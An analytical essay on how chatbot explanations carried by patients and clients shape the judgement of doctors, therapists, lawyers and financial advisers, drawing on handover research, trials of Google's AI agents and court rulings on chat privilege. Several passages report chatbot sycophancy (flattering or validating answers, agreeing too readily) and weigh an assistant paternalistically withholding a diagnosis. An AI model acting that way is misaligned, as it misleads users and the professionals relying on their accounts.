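Nearly every call included the diagnosis, but only about a third included the examination findings. The new format gave doctors more opportunity to ask questions and made it clearer where the patient was going, but it didn't increase how much of the evidence was passed on. Doctors followed the format in only 29% of calls, so this was a weak test of it.

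The format's designers also followed expert advice that handoffs should focus on clinical judgement and uncertainty rather than recite data, which is nearly the opposite of the observations-first view. The advice makes sense when the receiving doctor can look up the data in a shared record, but a doctor seeing the breathless man has no record of what he noticed at home unless he brings one.

Structured handovers reduce omissions and make it clearer who should do what, but no study seems to have shown that they stop a wrong diagnosis from being passed on. A form that requires a diagnosis might even make this more likely.

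Kshatri proposes that the sender give the most likely diagnosis, the main alternatives and the degree of uncertainty instead of a single label. For example, "anxiety" would become "Panic-like symptoms but tachycardia [a fast heartbeat] persists", followed by a warning that nobody has fully ruled out a clot in the lung. This wording might help because it keeps the observation that doesn't fit the label, but nobody has tested it.

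Frye and colleagues recommend that the outgoing and incoming doctors see the patient together. In their case of the young woman with the migraine label, the first doctor had found her alert, but the second examined her alone and found her drowsy. If they had seen her together, they might have noticed the change earlier. A patient who brings a note from an assistant has an advantage, because he was present for everything it describes and the doctor can question him about it.

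### Judging the evidence before the context

Forensic scientists have a more direct way to protect a judgement from earlier conclusions. They developed it because examiners who compare fingerprints or DNA often know a lot about the suspect.

In 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that each had judged to be a match about five years earlier. They falsely told the examiners that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three examiners said the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and only one repeated the original judgement. In 2011, Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 DNA analysts a mixed sample from a real sexual assault case without telling them about the case. The original analysts, who knew the background, had concluded that a particular suspect could have contributed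 to the sample. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four found the evidence inconclusive.

Both studies are small, and the second also reflects ordinary disagreement between analysts. But they helped make the case for sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA analysis in 2008. The analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample and writes down the interpretation. Only then does the analyst see the suspect's profile and compare the two. A later version lets examiners revise their first judgement but requires them to record the change. The written judgement lets others see whether the evidence or the context led to the conclusion.

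Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to other expert decisions in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded* (2021). They suggest ordering information by how objective and relevant it is and how strongly it could bias the reader. For the breathless man, the flight and the symptoms would come first. His old diagnosis would come next, because it is relevant and well established but also likely to influence the doctor, and the chatbot's conclusion would come last.

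A note can follow this order, but the doctor can still glance at the bottom first, whereas in a forensic laboratory a colleague can hold the context back. An app could hide the explanations until the doctor has entered a first impression, but few doctors would have time for that in a short visit. Order alone may also make little difference. In the experiments by Everett and Xu, changing whether the AI's advice came first had no detectable effect on final accuracy.

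A doctor's work also differs from a fingerprint examiner's because the doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, whereas a fingerprint has the same ridges whatever the examiner suspects. Leaving out the word "clot" would protect the doctor's independent judgement, but it would also remove a reason to examine the man's leg. So for a dangerous illness, the facts at the top of the note have to be specific enough to prompt the right tests on their own.

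### Google's visit-preparation agent

Google's assistant for preparing for medical visits produces something close to a handover note. Tan and colleagues tested it with 802 American adults, who held 866 conversations between November 2025 and May 2026. They randomly assigned about a fifth of the people they enrolled to a control chatbot and the rest to one of two versions of the assistant. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

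The agent followed a ten-step plan and the control chatbot didn't, but both wrote summaries. The trial therefore compares guided conversations with unguided ones, and can't show whether a summary is better than none.

Three primary care doctors, who didn't know the study's design, rated 272 of the completed conversations. They judged 67.2% of the agent's conversations comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the control chatbot's. They rated both highly for medical safety. Patients who used the agent were also more likely to feel prepared for their visit (73.8%, compared with 57.0% in the control group) and confident about what to ask (81.4%, compared with 67.1%).

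The doctors' and patients' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. A patient can therefore feel well prepared after a conversation that a doctor would find incomplete, and a developer who only asks users whether they like the notes might not make the notes more useful to doctors.

The agent's weakest step was asking about the patient's situation. Doctors found its questions sufficiently complete in 74.6% of conversations, compared with 63.9% for the control chatbot. The assistant would need to ask the breathless man about his flight to include it in his note. Tan and colleagues designed the agent to collect only enough context to tailor its advice, and they say a tool meant to give doctors a detailed history might need to ask much more. But many users might not answer, since 42% of the conversations ended before the agent had finished its plan.

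The agent's summaries come close to what the observations-first view recommends. Their four headings are the reason for the visit, relevant medical history, what to expect, and questions to ask. The agent's instructions also forbid it to diagnose. But a summary can still give the doctor a diagnosis in one of its questions. In a sample summary that the researchers gave the agent to imitate, one of the patient's questions begins "If the blurry vision is caused by diabetes".

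Patients may also want to discuss causes. Those who listed the cause of their illness as a topic were more confident about making the most of the visit. This result was exploratory, and these patients may have differed from the others in many ways, but it suggests that a note limited to observations would leave out something patients value.

The trial did not measure what the patients' own doctors decided. The three reviewers who rated the safety of the suggested topics had to consider whether the topics might "inappropriately alter the doctor's clinical judgements" or distress the patient. They rated the topics favourably in more than 90% of conversations, but these ratings were predictions, and the evidence on inherited diagnoses suggests that doctors are poor at noticing changes even in their own judgement.

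A follow-up survey two weeks later reached only 59 people who had since seen a clinician. Among them, 33 of the 46 who had used the agent and 9 of the 13 in the control group had raised the topics they prepared. The sample is too small to compare the groups, but it suggests that many patients use such a list once they have one.

### A history taken by AMIE

In the Boston study of AMIE, Google's diagnostic system, the doctor received the AI's account directly. Brodeur and colleagues had AMIE summarise each patient's history and invite corrections before it named any possible diagnoses. This resembles the last step of I-PASS, where the receiver repeats the information back.

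The check matters because an error in the history could end up in the note. AMIE once told a patient that an operation was still to come when it had already happened, and a doctor supervising the conversation corrected the mistake. A patient using an assistant at home would have to catch such a mistake alone.

The patients' doctors completed surveys about 60 visits. For 16 of these, they said they had not had a chance to read the material from AMIE. For the other 44, they found the material helpful in 75% of cases and thought it might have changed what they did in 57%. They described it as somewhat harmful only once.

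Nobody checked whether these changes were improvements. Doctors said in interviews that their visits had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, which left more time for discussion and advice. That could save time when the history is complete, but a doctor who only verified an incomplete history would never find out about the flight. Some of the doctors who had supervised AMIE's conversations warned about this kind of reliance, and about anchoring on its diagnoses.

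The study had no group of patients who received only a history, so it can't separate the value of AMIE's questions from the effect of its conclusions. It does show that a doctor may not read a note even when a research team delivers it.

### Two notes for the breathless man

Suppose the man flew on Monday, became breathless on Tuesday and consults the assistant on Wednesday evening. He skipped his water tablet, the drug that drains fluid, on the day of the flight. The assistant tells him to go to an emergency department immediately and writes a note for him to take. A poor one might read:

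For example, a handover to a doctor might say that the patient is a 60-year-old man with chronic heart failure who recently returned from a trip. His heart failure has been worse since Tuesday, after he missed a dose of his diuretic, and he gets breathless on exertion. The handover would also include his questions for the doctor: "Should I take more water tablets?" and "How can I stop my heart failure from getting worse?"

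The note is persuasive because much of it is true. The missed tablet is a real reason to suspect heart failure. But the note presents the man's guess as an established diagnosis and calls his trouble on the stairs "exertional dyspnoea", which sounds like a doctor's finding. It reduces eleven hours in a seat to "a trip", leaves out his aching calf and ends with two questions that assume the answer.

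A better note would keep what happened apart from what it might mean:

> **In my own words:** "I'm short of breath and have to stop halfway up the stairs."
>
> **What happened**
> - Monday: I took an eleven-hour flight, hardly left my seat, and skipped my water tablet.
> - Tuesday: I woke up short of breath. By evening my left calf ached.
> - Wednesday (today): I'm no better. I have no chest pain, and my weight is the same as last week.
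>
> **My history:** I have had heart failure for four years and have never had a blood clot. I have my list of medicines with me.
>
> **Not known yet:** My oxygen level, whether my leg is swollen, and what an electrocardiogram or a scan would show.
>
> **My question:** What could be causing this, and what do you need to rule out tonight?
>
> **Possible explanations from an AI chatbot**
>
> The chatbot had only the information above. Please form your own first impression before reading these.
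> - *A clot in the lung.* For: the long flight, the ache in one calf, and breathlessness that began the next day. Against: no chest pain and no earlier clot.
> - *Worsening heart failure.* For: four years of heart failure and the missed tablet. Against: no weight gain.
>
> I suspected heart failure before I asked the chatbot, which suggested the clot.

The facts listed against each explanation make it somewhat less likely but don't rule it out. For example, many people with a clot in the lung have no chest pain. The last two sentences show the doctor where each idea came from. If the chatbot had only agreed with the man about heart failure, the note should include that, because the chatbot's agreement would add little to what the doctor could already work out from the facts.

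This note still influences the doctor, because somebody chose to put the flight first and most doctors would suspect a clot before they reached the chatbot's suggestions. But the doctor can see the reasons for that suspicion and check them, whereas no one could tell from the first note what had been left out.

### Which features have evidence behind them

The best evidence is for writing the information down. Frye and colleagues cite research in which spoken handoffs lost a lot of information even when the receiver took notes, while a written document combined with a conversation lost very little. A note would also preserve the possibilities that many people in the British experiment forgot or discarded. The I-PASS studies support using consistent headings, though only for trained professionals.

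The evidence for putting observations before explanations is indirect, coming from forensic science and the study of triage notes in American veterans' hospitals. The recommendation to keep the patient's own words is an inference from the way medical terms can make a vague complaint sound like a finding. No study seems to have compared handovers in the patient's words with handovers in medical terms.

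Listing more than one explanation has better support. In Kostopoulou's research, family doctors made more accurate diagnoses after seeing a list of possible explanations early on. AMIE's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 56% of cases, its top three included it in 75%, and its full list of up to seven included it in 90%, so most of the gain came from the second and third suggestions. But a longer list takes longer to read and may prompt unnecessary tests, so two or three explanations, plus any other that would be dangerous to miss, seems a reasonable compromise. That number is a judgement, since nobody has tested lists of different lengths in patients' notes.

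A note should probably not say how sure the assistant is, although handoff guidance asks doctors to state their certainty and Kshatri's proposed wording includes it. Brodeur and colleagues examined AMIE's internal reasoning and found that the system grew more confident as conversations went on, whether or not it was right, and that its confidence did not predict its accuracy. A figure such as "80% likely" could therefore mislead the doctor. Listing the facts for and against each explanation would give the doctor something to check.

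That feature is itself an inference. It could help a doctor notice evidence that doesn't fit, like the spreading pain that many students in Basel never asked about. But the assistant has to sort the facts correctly, and a similar instruction made most of the models in Zuo's study less accurate. An assistant that agreed too readily with the man might also list many facts for heart failure and few against it.

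Labelling the explanations as coming from a chatbot is also untested. The label would let a careful doctor avoid counting the same facts twice, but many doctors may not use it, since those in van den Berge's experiment didn't adjust their trust to the source's record.

Tan and colleagues cite earlier reviews which found that patients given lists of possible questions asked more questions. Nobody has shown that this improves the diagnosis, and the preference for open questions is an inference from the risk that a closed one will carry an assumption. The line about what nobody knows yet is adapted from I-PASS, in which the sender lists the tasks still to do.

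The man can also borrow the last step of I-PASS and ask the doctor to summarise briefly what they have understood. If the doctor says "breathless, heart failure, missed a tablet" and leaves out the flight, the man can mention it again. In the 32-hospital study, the share of spoken handoffs in which the receiver summarised well rose from 31% to 83%, but those receivers had learned to expect this step. A frightened patient may find it hard to ask for a summary, and a doctor may find the request odd.

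The order of the note matters most when there is little time to read it. The better note would take about a minute to read, and a triage nurse may look at only the first few lines or ask the man to put his phone away. He then has to tell the nurse the main facts himself: he is short of breath, he sat on a plane for eleven hours on Monday, and his left calf aches.

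## How the problem differs in law, psychotherapy and financial advice

A doctor who doubts the breathless man's explanation can examine his leg and scan his lungs that night. Therapists, lawyers and financial advisers often have no such check, or have to wait years for the result. Some of their clients have also acted on an assistant's answer before the first meeting. Researchers have studied these fields much less than medicine. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and from professionals describing their own clients, so it shows more about what clients bring to a meeting than about how that changes the professional's judgement.

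### Diagnoses that depend on the client's account

The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports a survey of 1,242 licensed American psychologists in April 2026. It found that 39% had talked with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves, and 35% had patients who used it as an additional mental health professional. The completion rate was only 6.3%, and psychologists whose patients used AI in these ways may have been more likely to respond.

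The figures also count psychologists, not patients. If one patient in a hundred had used AI for self-diagnosis and each psychologist had seen 50 patients, about 39% of psychologists would have seen at least one such patient. So the survey doesn't establish whether AI self-diagnosis is rare or common among people in therapy.

*Increasing self- and desired psychiatric diagnoses among emerging adults* (Neumann, Steiner-Hofbauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an Austrian survey of 93 clinical psychologists who regularly carry out diagnostic assessments. About 45% had met patients who said they had already diagnosed themselves, and 42% had met patients who asked for a particular diagnosis. By far the most common diagnoses were attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and autism. Most of these patients seem to have got their ideas from social media, online tests, friends or family. But one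 psychologist who had diagnosed bipolar disorder instead of ADHD recalled that the patient rejected the diagnosis "because the AI says something different."

No scan or blood test can settle whether someone has ADHD, so psychologists rely heavily on interviews and questionnaires. A patient who has learned the criteria may answer to fit them, deliberately or not. The patient's theory can therefore change the evidence in a psychological assessment, whereas the simulated heart attack patient in Basel described the same pain whichever diagnosis the doctor had heard.

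One of the Austrian psychologists said that patients answer yes when asked whether they have a short attention span, but say one to two hours when asked how long they can concentrate in a lecture. This supports the observations-first view, because an assistant that asked about lectures would help the patient report a detail that the psychologist could use and that "short attention span" leaves out.

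Online tests have a similar weakness. Neumann and colleagues cite a review which found that, for most ADHD self-report scales, fewer than one in five people with a positive result had the condition. As an invented example, suppose that 50 people in 1,000 have ADHD and a questionnaire correctly flags 45 of them. If it also flags 190 of the other 950 (20%), only 19% of its positive results are correct. If reading about the criteria beforehand doubled the false positives to 380, that share would fall to 11%. The shares would be higher in a clinic, because people who seek an assessment are more likely than average to have ADHD, but familiarity with the criteria would still lower them.

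Psychologists can look for evidence from other people. One described a case in which the parents remembered a calm, unremarkable child and school records supported their account, but the patient remembered a very different childhood. Patients have less influence over these sources, although parents and teachers can also overlook a quiet child's difficulties. Collecting this evidence takes time, and one psychologist said these assessments take at least twice as long.

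Even then, the psychologist's conclusion may not be final. Some patients went from one psychologist to the next until they got the diagnosis they wanted. One patient sent the new report to a psychologist who had turned them down. That psychologist noticed that the patient's answers about childhood had completely changed, and took this as a sign that the patient had learned what to say. That is plausible, but that psychologist could also have been wrong the first time.

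The survey can't show how often psychologists themselves are swayed. It covered cases where their diagnosis differed from the patient's, so the responses came from psychologists who had resisted the patient's view. A psychologist who had accepted a patient's mistaken theory would believe the diagnosis was right and have nothing to report.

A therapist may also hear an AI's interpretation of someone who isn't in the room. *What ChatGPT Gets Wrong About Therapy* describes a clinician's work with a couple in frequent conflict. ChatGPT had called the wife's communication "abusive" and suggested that she had narcissistic traits, based only on the husband's account. The clinician knew about the husband's hypersensitivity and history of trauma, and could compare ChatGPT's judgment with what had happened in earlier sessions. A therapist treating the husband alone would have had much less information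 to check it against.

In *Every Mental Health Practice Needs a Position on Clients’ Use of AI*, Wallace describes a similar fictional case, based on several real ones, in which a woman who suspects an affair pastes her partner's texts into a chatbot. Because she still has the texts, her therapist can read them before hearing the chatbot's interpretation, which is impossible when a client has only described a quarrel to the chatbot from memory.

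Sycophancy may be a particular risk in psychotherapy, because people often come to a chatbot for comfort. In a survey of American psychologists, 68% of those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots had discussed or noticed that patients felt supported or validated, and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. But 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping. Validation can help patients who judge themselves too harshly, and the survey doesn't separate them from patients whose mistaken beliefs the chatbot confirmed.

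Experts in NPR's *How are you using AI?* (2026) argue that therapists should ask clients about their AI use. The answer can matter for treatment as well as diagnosis. The Austrian psychologists thought patients most often wanted a diagnosis to relieve guilt, belong to a group or gain recognition, and less often to get treatment. An assistant that left out the patient's own theory would hide a useful clue, as it would with Robert Shpiner's imagined headache patient.

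### Letters that the lawyer sees too late

A legal client may have done something irreversible before getting professional advice. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reports a British survey in which 233 of 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute had discussed it with a chatbot. Only 6% of those chatbot users relied on AI alone. As a group, they were less likely than other people to have had help from a solicitor or barrister, but somewhat more likely to have gone to a legal helpline or the charity Citizens Advice. The expert who advises them later is therefore often not a lawyer.

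Some of these users wanted a document as well as an explanation. Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* reports that they asked chatbots to write complaints, refund requests and formal warnings from scratch. One asked for a script for a phone call with a bailiff. The researchers read chats from 77 people, so they could see what users requested but not what they sent. Once a letter is sent, it stays in the other side's file, so a mistake in it is harder to correct than a badly described symptom, which a patient can clarify at the appointment.

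*Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) gives an example of how a correct answer can mislead. A business owner asks a chatbot whether a late shipment entitles her to cancel a contract, and it directs her to the relevant paragraph. She has emailed the supplier agreeing to wait another week, but like the breathless man with his flight, she doesn't mention it because she doesn't know it matters. A lawyer can ask what she told the supplier if she sees one first, but if she has already sent a cancellation letter drafted by the chatbot, she may have broken the contract herself.

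A client's question can also be too narrow. Davies, a criminal defence lawyer in Kansas, notes that people facing a charge naturally ask how to get it dismissed. The answer may contain little about the evidence against them, which they need to understand before they turn down an offer from the prosecution. Clients sometimes send Davies 20 pages of AI research when they have one question. If a chatbot cites a promising ruling from Tennessee, Davies has to check what the court decided and whether Kansas follows the same rule, and may still not know what happened between the client and the police.

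Other lawyers describe clients who have settled on a theory. According to Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, clients of an Ohio firm have told its lawyers what outcome to expect, based on AI advice that contradicted the firm's own. An employment lawyer in Ontario has had clients who wanted to bring legally invalid claims against managers or colleagues. A family solicitor writing for Chambers says clients quote ChatGPT on their likely outcome without understanding how much discretion judges have. In New Law Journal's *The rise of the 'ChatGPT client' rattles the profession* (2026), chief executive Peter Ambrose criticises long, AI-written complaints full of irrelevant cases. Clients also use AI to draft letters before action, which threaten court proceedings.

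These lawyers have a commercial interest in the subject, and they are more likely to remember a client who wasted their time than one whose chatbot found a good argument. Their accounts also describe clients' expectations, not changes in the lawyers' own opinions.

Both firms in Robert's article now bring up AI use when they take on a client. LawFuel's *The AI-Armed Client Sees Lawyers Rewriting Their Fee Agreements* (2026) describes lawyers who charge extra for dealing with AI material. The fee pays for real work, but it could also encourage clients to present the chatbot's ideas as their own, as some of Ding and Wang's Chinese patients did.

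### When the other side can read the chat

Doctors advise one another to read the patient's AI conversation, but a lawyer who reads a client's also has to consider who else may read it. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Washington Post had found chat histories used in 12 legal cases.

In the United States, two rules let people withhold some legal preparation from an opponent. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer made for legal advice, and the work product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner*, the New York federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) decided that neither rule covered a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. This appeared to be the first American ruling on the question.

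Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning that he was the target of an investigation. When the FBI searched his home, it seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers argued that he had made the documents in order to talk to counsel, with whom he later shared their contents.

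Rakoff rejected the claim of privilege for three reasons:

- Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and a lawyer.
- They were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including in litigation.
- Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice from it. Rakoff called this a closer question, and wrote that the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude.

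Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own initiative and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. However, his lawyers conceded that the documents later affected their strategy. This is rare direct evidence that a client's work with an AI changed what an expert did, although it is unclear from the ruling whether the change was an improvement.

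Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that the ruling is flawed and threatens the legal help that AI can provide. They say it would deny privilege even to a defendant who used an AI translator.

Several other courts have protected AI conversations. *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a review by the law firm Baker Donelson, counts at least eight American rulings on AI material in about four months. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the court reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons", so typing information into one does not amount to disclosing it to an opponent. *Morgan v. V2X* and *Assini v. Hayward* also protected people who were representing themselves. The *Morgan* court distinguished such people from Heppner, who had lawyers but used Claude without their direction.

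If courts follow this distinction, a person without a lawyer could have more protection than a person who has one but consults a chatbot on their own. *Tate Group v. Legacy* doesn't fit this pattern as well, because the court protected most of a company representative's ChatGPT conversations and openly disagreed with Rakoff. No appeal court had ruled when Baker Donelson wrote, and none of the decisions binds other courts.

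This uncertainty affects what a handover note should contain. The note for the breathless man's doctor lists the facts against each explanation. A similar note by a defendant would list the weak points of the defence, and under Rakoff's reasoning prosecutors could read it even if the defendant had written it only for a lawyer. Leaving out the theories, as the observations-first view recommends, doesn't remove this risk, because a plain statement of what happened may be an admission.

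Davies advises clients to write down the decision they face, the facts they think matter and what worries them most, with an AI's help if they need it. This is sensible in most disputes, but someone facing criminal charges would be safer writing the list without an assistant or asking a lawyer first. Rakoff contrasted Heppner's documents with confidential notes a client prepares for a lawyer, because Heppner had shared the contents with Claude before his lawyers saw them.

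Pasting a lawyer's advice into a chatbot carries a further risk. Heppner had given Claude information from his lawyers, and Rakoff held that doing so waived any privilege over it. One person in the British survey asked a chatbot to explain their own solicitor's email "in normal person language". British law on such chats may differ, but Family Law's *SRA warns solicitors over AI hallucinations* reports a similar concern from a British tribunal. Discussing case preparation, the tribunal observed that putting client letters into an open AI tool could permanently waive privilege.

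### Plans that take years to fail

Cohen (2026), in *AI told this client when to retire. Mission Wealth's advisors disagreed*, cites a poll in which 18% of American adults had sought financial guidance from AI in the past year. Delegates at a British conference heard that clients are starting to bring AI-generated plans and to check their advisers' recommendations with AI (Professional Adviser, *Advisers see clients arrive with AI-generated plans*, 2026). Randall (2026), in *Clients are using AI to challenge financial advice, Pacific Life survey finds*, reports that clients in the United States are also using AI to challenge financial advice. In another article, 68% of advisers worried that people who turn to AI without professional guidance would be misled (Professional Adviser, *Advisers concerned clients are being misled by AI*, 2026).

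Much of this research comes from companies that sell financial products or advice. It records what clients do and what advisers fear, but it doesn't compare the recommendations advisers make with and without seeing an AI plan.

Most Americans who consult AI about money don't act on the answer, according to New York Life research described in *AI financial advice sparks demand for human advisors among Gen Z* (Randall, 2026). *Clients with advisors more likely to act on unchecked AI answers* (Almazora, 2026) reports a study by Evergreen.ai, which sells an AI advice app. The study found that investors who already pay for advice are the most likely to trust a chatbot's answer without checking it. Both findings can be true, since people with advisers could act more often than others even if most people don't act. If Evergreen.ai is right, having an adviser protects a client only when the client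 mentions the chatbot's answer before using it.

A financial adviser can check much of an AI plan directly, by reading account statements and redoing the arithmetic, but the plan's assumptions are harder to check. Suppose a woman retires at 62 with $800,000 and withdraws $50,000 at the end of each year, with all amounts adjusted for inflation. If her investments earn 5% a year above inflation, as a chatbot assumed, the money lasts until she is about 95. If they earn 3%, it runs out when she is about 84. After five years she would have roughly $745,000 at 5% and $662,000 at 3%, a difference that she and her adviser could easily attribute to a few bad years in the market.

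A financial adviser also has to ask how a client would feel about losing money, and so relies on self-report as a therapist does. If a chatbot has told the client that she is a "growth investor", she may answer a risk questionnaire accordingly, and the adviser has no equivalent of a medical scan to check her answers against.

### Speed, access and action

The table compares typical cases in each field by how soon a mistake becomes apparent, what the expert can examine, and what the user may already have done.

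| Field | How soon a mistake shows | What the expert can examine directly | What the user may already have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Often hours or days in an acute illness, longer in a slow one | The body, with tests and scans | Delayed care, stopped a drug or refused a test |
| Psychotherapy | Often months or years, sometimes never | Behaviour in the session, but mostly the client's account of life outside it | Adopted a label or confronted a partner |
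| Law | Days if an opponent objects, months or years if a court has to decide | Contracts, letters and rulings, but not unrecorded conversations | Sent a letter, made an admission or missed a deadline |
| Financial advice | At once for a wrong sum, years for a wrong assumption | Accounts and tax records, but not future returns | Sold investments or given notice at work |

Slow feedback weakens the view that the problem is the expert's responsibility, because professionals have little chance to learn which clients' theories they accepted too easily. A psychologist who wrongly confirms ADHD may see a relieved patient and take the relief as a sign of success. A financial adviser who accepts a client's optimistic estimate of returns may retire before the client's money runs out.

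Unlike the other fields, law has an opposing lawyer to check the client's theory. That lawyer has every reason to look for weaknesses in it, and is less likely to adopt it than a lawyer who has heard it from a worried client. In the late shipment case, the supplier's lawyer would probably find the email agreeing to wait another week. But by then the business owner has sent her cancellation letter, and the supplier can use it against her.

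## Whether the assistant should look ahead at all

The chatbot in the late shipment case answered the business owner's question correctly. If it had also considered what she would do next, it might have asked what she had told the supplier, or suggested that a lawyer see the letter before she sent it. Looking ahead means letting the user's likely next step affect the reply. This can be as mild as asking one extra question, or as strong as keeping a conclusion from the user so that a professional hears the facts without it. Most objections concern the stronger form.

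### Reasons to look ahead

People are usually responsible for harm that they could have foreseen and easily avoided. Developers can foresee that a chatbot's explanation will reach a professional, because they advertise their products as help in preparing for appointments. They also have evidence that users act on what chatbots tell them. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a large majority of users followed a chatbot's personal advice, even when the stakes were high. In a Stanford experiment described in the Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, people who received flattering answers about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, and they found those answers more trustworthy. The experiment was about disputes, so it's more relevant to someone about to see a therapist or a lawyer than to someone about to see a doctor.

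A developer can foresee an average effect without knowing whether a particular user will see an expert. But users often indicate that they will, by mentioning an appointment or asking what to tell the doctor, and assistants can increasingly draw on earlier chats. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version has a section on using memories, previous conversations and information from connected tools. A model that can use earlier conversations could connect a question about tiredness with the user's request last week for a doctor who works evenings.

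Even without such a clue, an assistant that expected a visit would be right slightly more often than not. In KFF's poll, 58% of Americans who had used AI for physical health said they later followed up with a provider. Nobody seems to have measured how often an assistant could tell from the conversation that a visit is coming.

An assistant also talks to far more people than any other source of advice. If it blames all breathlessness on the heart, it could give the same wrong idea to the patients of thousands of doctors, while a neighbour with that habit misleads only a few friends.

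Shared mistakes are worse than an equal number of unrelated ones, because a second opinion is less likely to catch them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two doctors each miss a clot in 10% of the patients who have one. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it in 1% of these patients. Suppose instead that the chatbot's explanation misleads every doctor who hears it in 5% of these patients, and that each doctor misses about 5.3% of the remaining clots for unrelated reasons. Each doctor still misses about 10% overall, so a hospital that tracked individual error rates would not notice the change. Both doctors now miss the clot in about 5.3% of these patients, about five times as often as before.

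The best reply is that scale also makes habits easier to correct. An AI company can change its assistant's habits faster than any medical school could change its graduates'. On the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI changed GPT-6 to flatter people less for everyone using ChatGPT on the free or Go plans or without signing in, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

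But a mistaken precaution would spread just as fast. More than 200 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If holding back a diagnosis kept one in a million of them from seeking urgent care, more than 200 people a week would miss or delay that care. The scale of these systems is a good reason to test any such habit, including holding back, before adopting it.

### Objections and replies

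The assistant works for the person who asked, and the breathless man never asked it to look after his doctor's reasoning. But most ways of looking ahead still give him a complete answer. A friend who was a nurse would tell him what she suspected and also make sure that he mentioned the flight, and he wouldn't think she had put his doctor's interests before his own. This doesn't justify holding back a conclusion, because he would then get less than he asked for. He might want the assistant to hold it back if he understood how it could mislead his doctor, but the assistant can find out by asking him.

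Many users won't see an expert soon, or at all. In *AI chatbots and patient safety need physician design*, the family doctor Tod Stillson (2026) describes a parent in rural Indiana who can't tell whether a child's sore throat needs a doctor, can't get a same-day appointment, and is forty minutes from the nearest urgent care clinic. Stillson reports that 70% of health conversations with AI take place outside clinic hours. If an assistant left the explanation to a doctor, this parent still wouldn't know whether the child needed one.

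The assistant should probably answer the user's question before asking whether they expect to see an expert, unless the answer depends on a missing fact. More than four-fifths of the chats in the Sichuan experiment ended after a single reply, so a user who receives only a question may never get an answer.

If the assistant doesn't ask whether the user will see an expert, it has to guess. Let b be the benefit of holding back for a user who does see one, and h the harm to a user who doesn't. If 58% of users see an expert, holding back breaks even when 0.58 × b = 0.42 × h, so b must be at least 72% of h. The benefit is uncertain, and it is negative if the assistant is accurate enough for its suggestions to help doctors on balance. The harm includes people not learning that they need urgent care. Holding back is therefore hard to justify as a general policy, and the calculation also leaves out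 the harm to people who see an expert only after waiting months.

Holding back can also be paternalistic, which means limiting someone's choices or information for their own good without their agreement. Whether it is deceptive depends on the wording. If the assistant tells the man it would rather not guess before a doctor examines him, he knows it has left something out. It would be lying if it said it had no idea what was wrong when it had already identified a clot as a possibility. A list of questions for the doctor falls between the two, because he could reasonably assume the assistant had nothing more to tell him.

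Doctors sometimes keep a tentative diagnosis to themselves until the test results arrive, but this is harder to justify for an assistant. The doctor ordered the tests and will normally be there to explain them, whereas the assistant may never hear from the user again. The assistant can instead offer a choice: "I have some possible explanations. Would you like them now, or after you've seen the doctor?" If the user chooses to wait, the assistant can hold back without overriding their wishes. The offer isn't quite neutral, though, because an anxious person may take it as bad news and imagine something worse than the truth.

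Finally, the assistant may guess the next step wrongly. The appointment may concern a different problem, the user may cancel it, or they may need a pharmacist today more than a doctor next week. The assistant can reduce this risk by preferring help that is useful whatever happens. A dated list of symptoms helps a doctor, a pharmacist, or a user who only wants to know whether they are getting better. By contrast, leaving out an explanation can help only if the visit takes place.

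### What developers' written rules cover

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes following relevant professional norms.

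Both sides could appeal to these values. An answer's influence on a doctor's diagnosis is arguably a foreseeable consequence, but withholding an explanation makes it harder for the user to understand and choose.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". OpenAI wants the model to raise consequences the user may have overlooked and help the user reflect. In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already changed their mind.

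By the same reasoning, the model could tell the breathless man that mentioning heart failure first might lead his doctor to consider fewer causes, but it couldn't decide for him that he would rather not hear about the clot. This is an inference from the email example, and the cases differ because the man's choice also affects his doctor's reasoning. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases.

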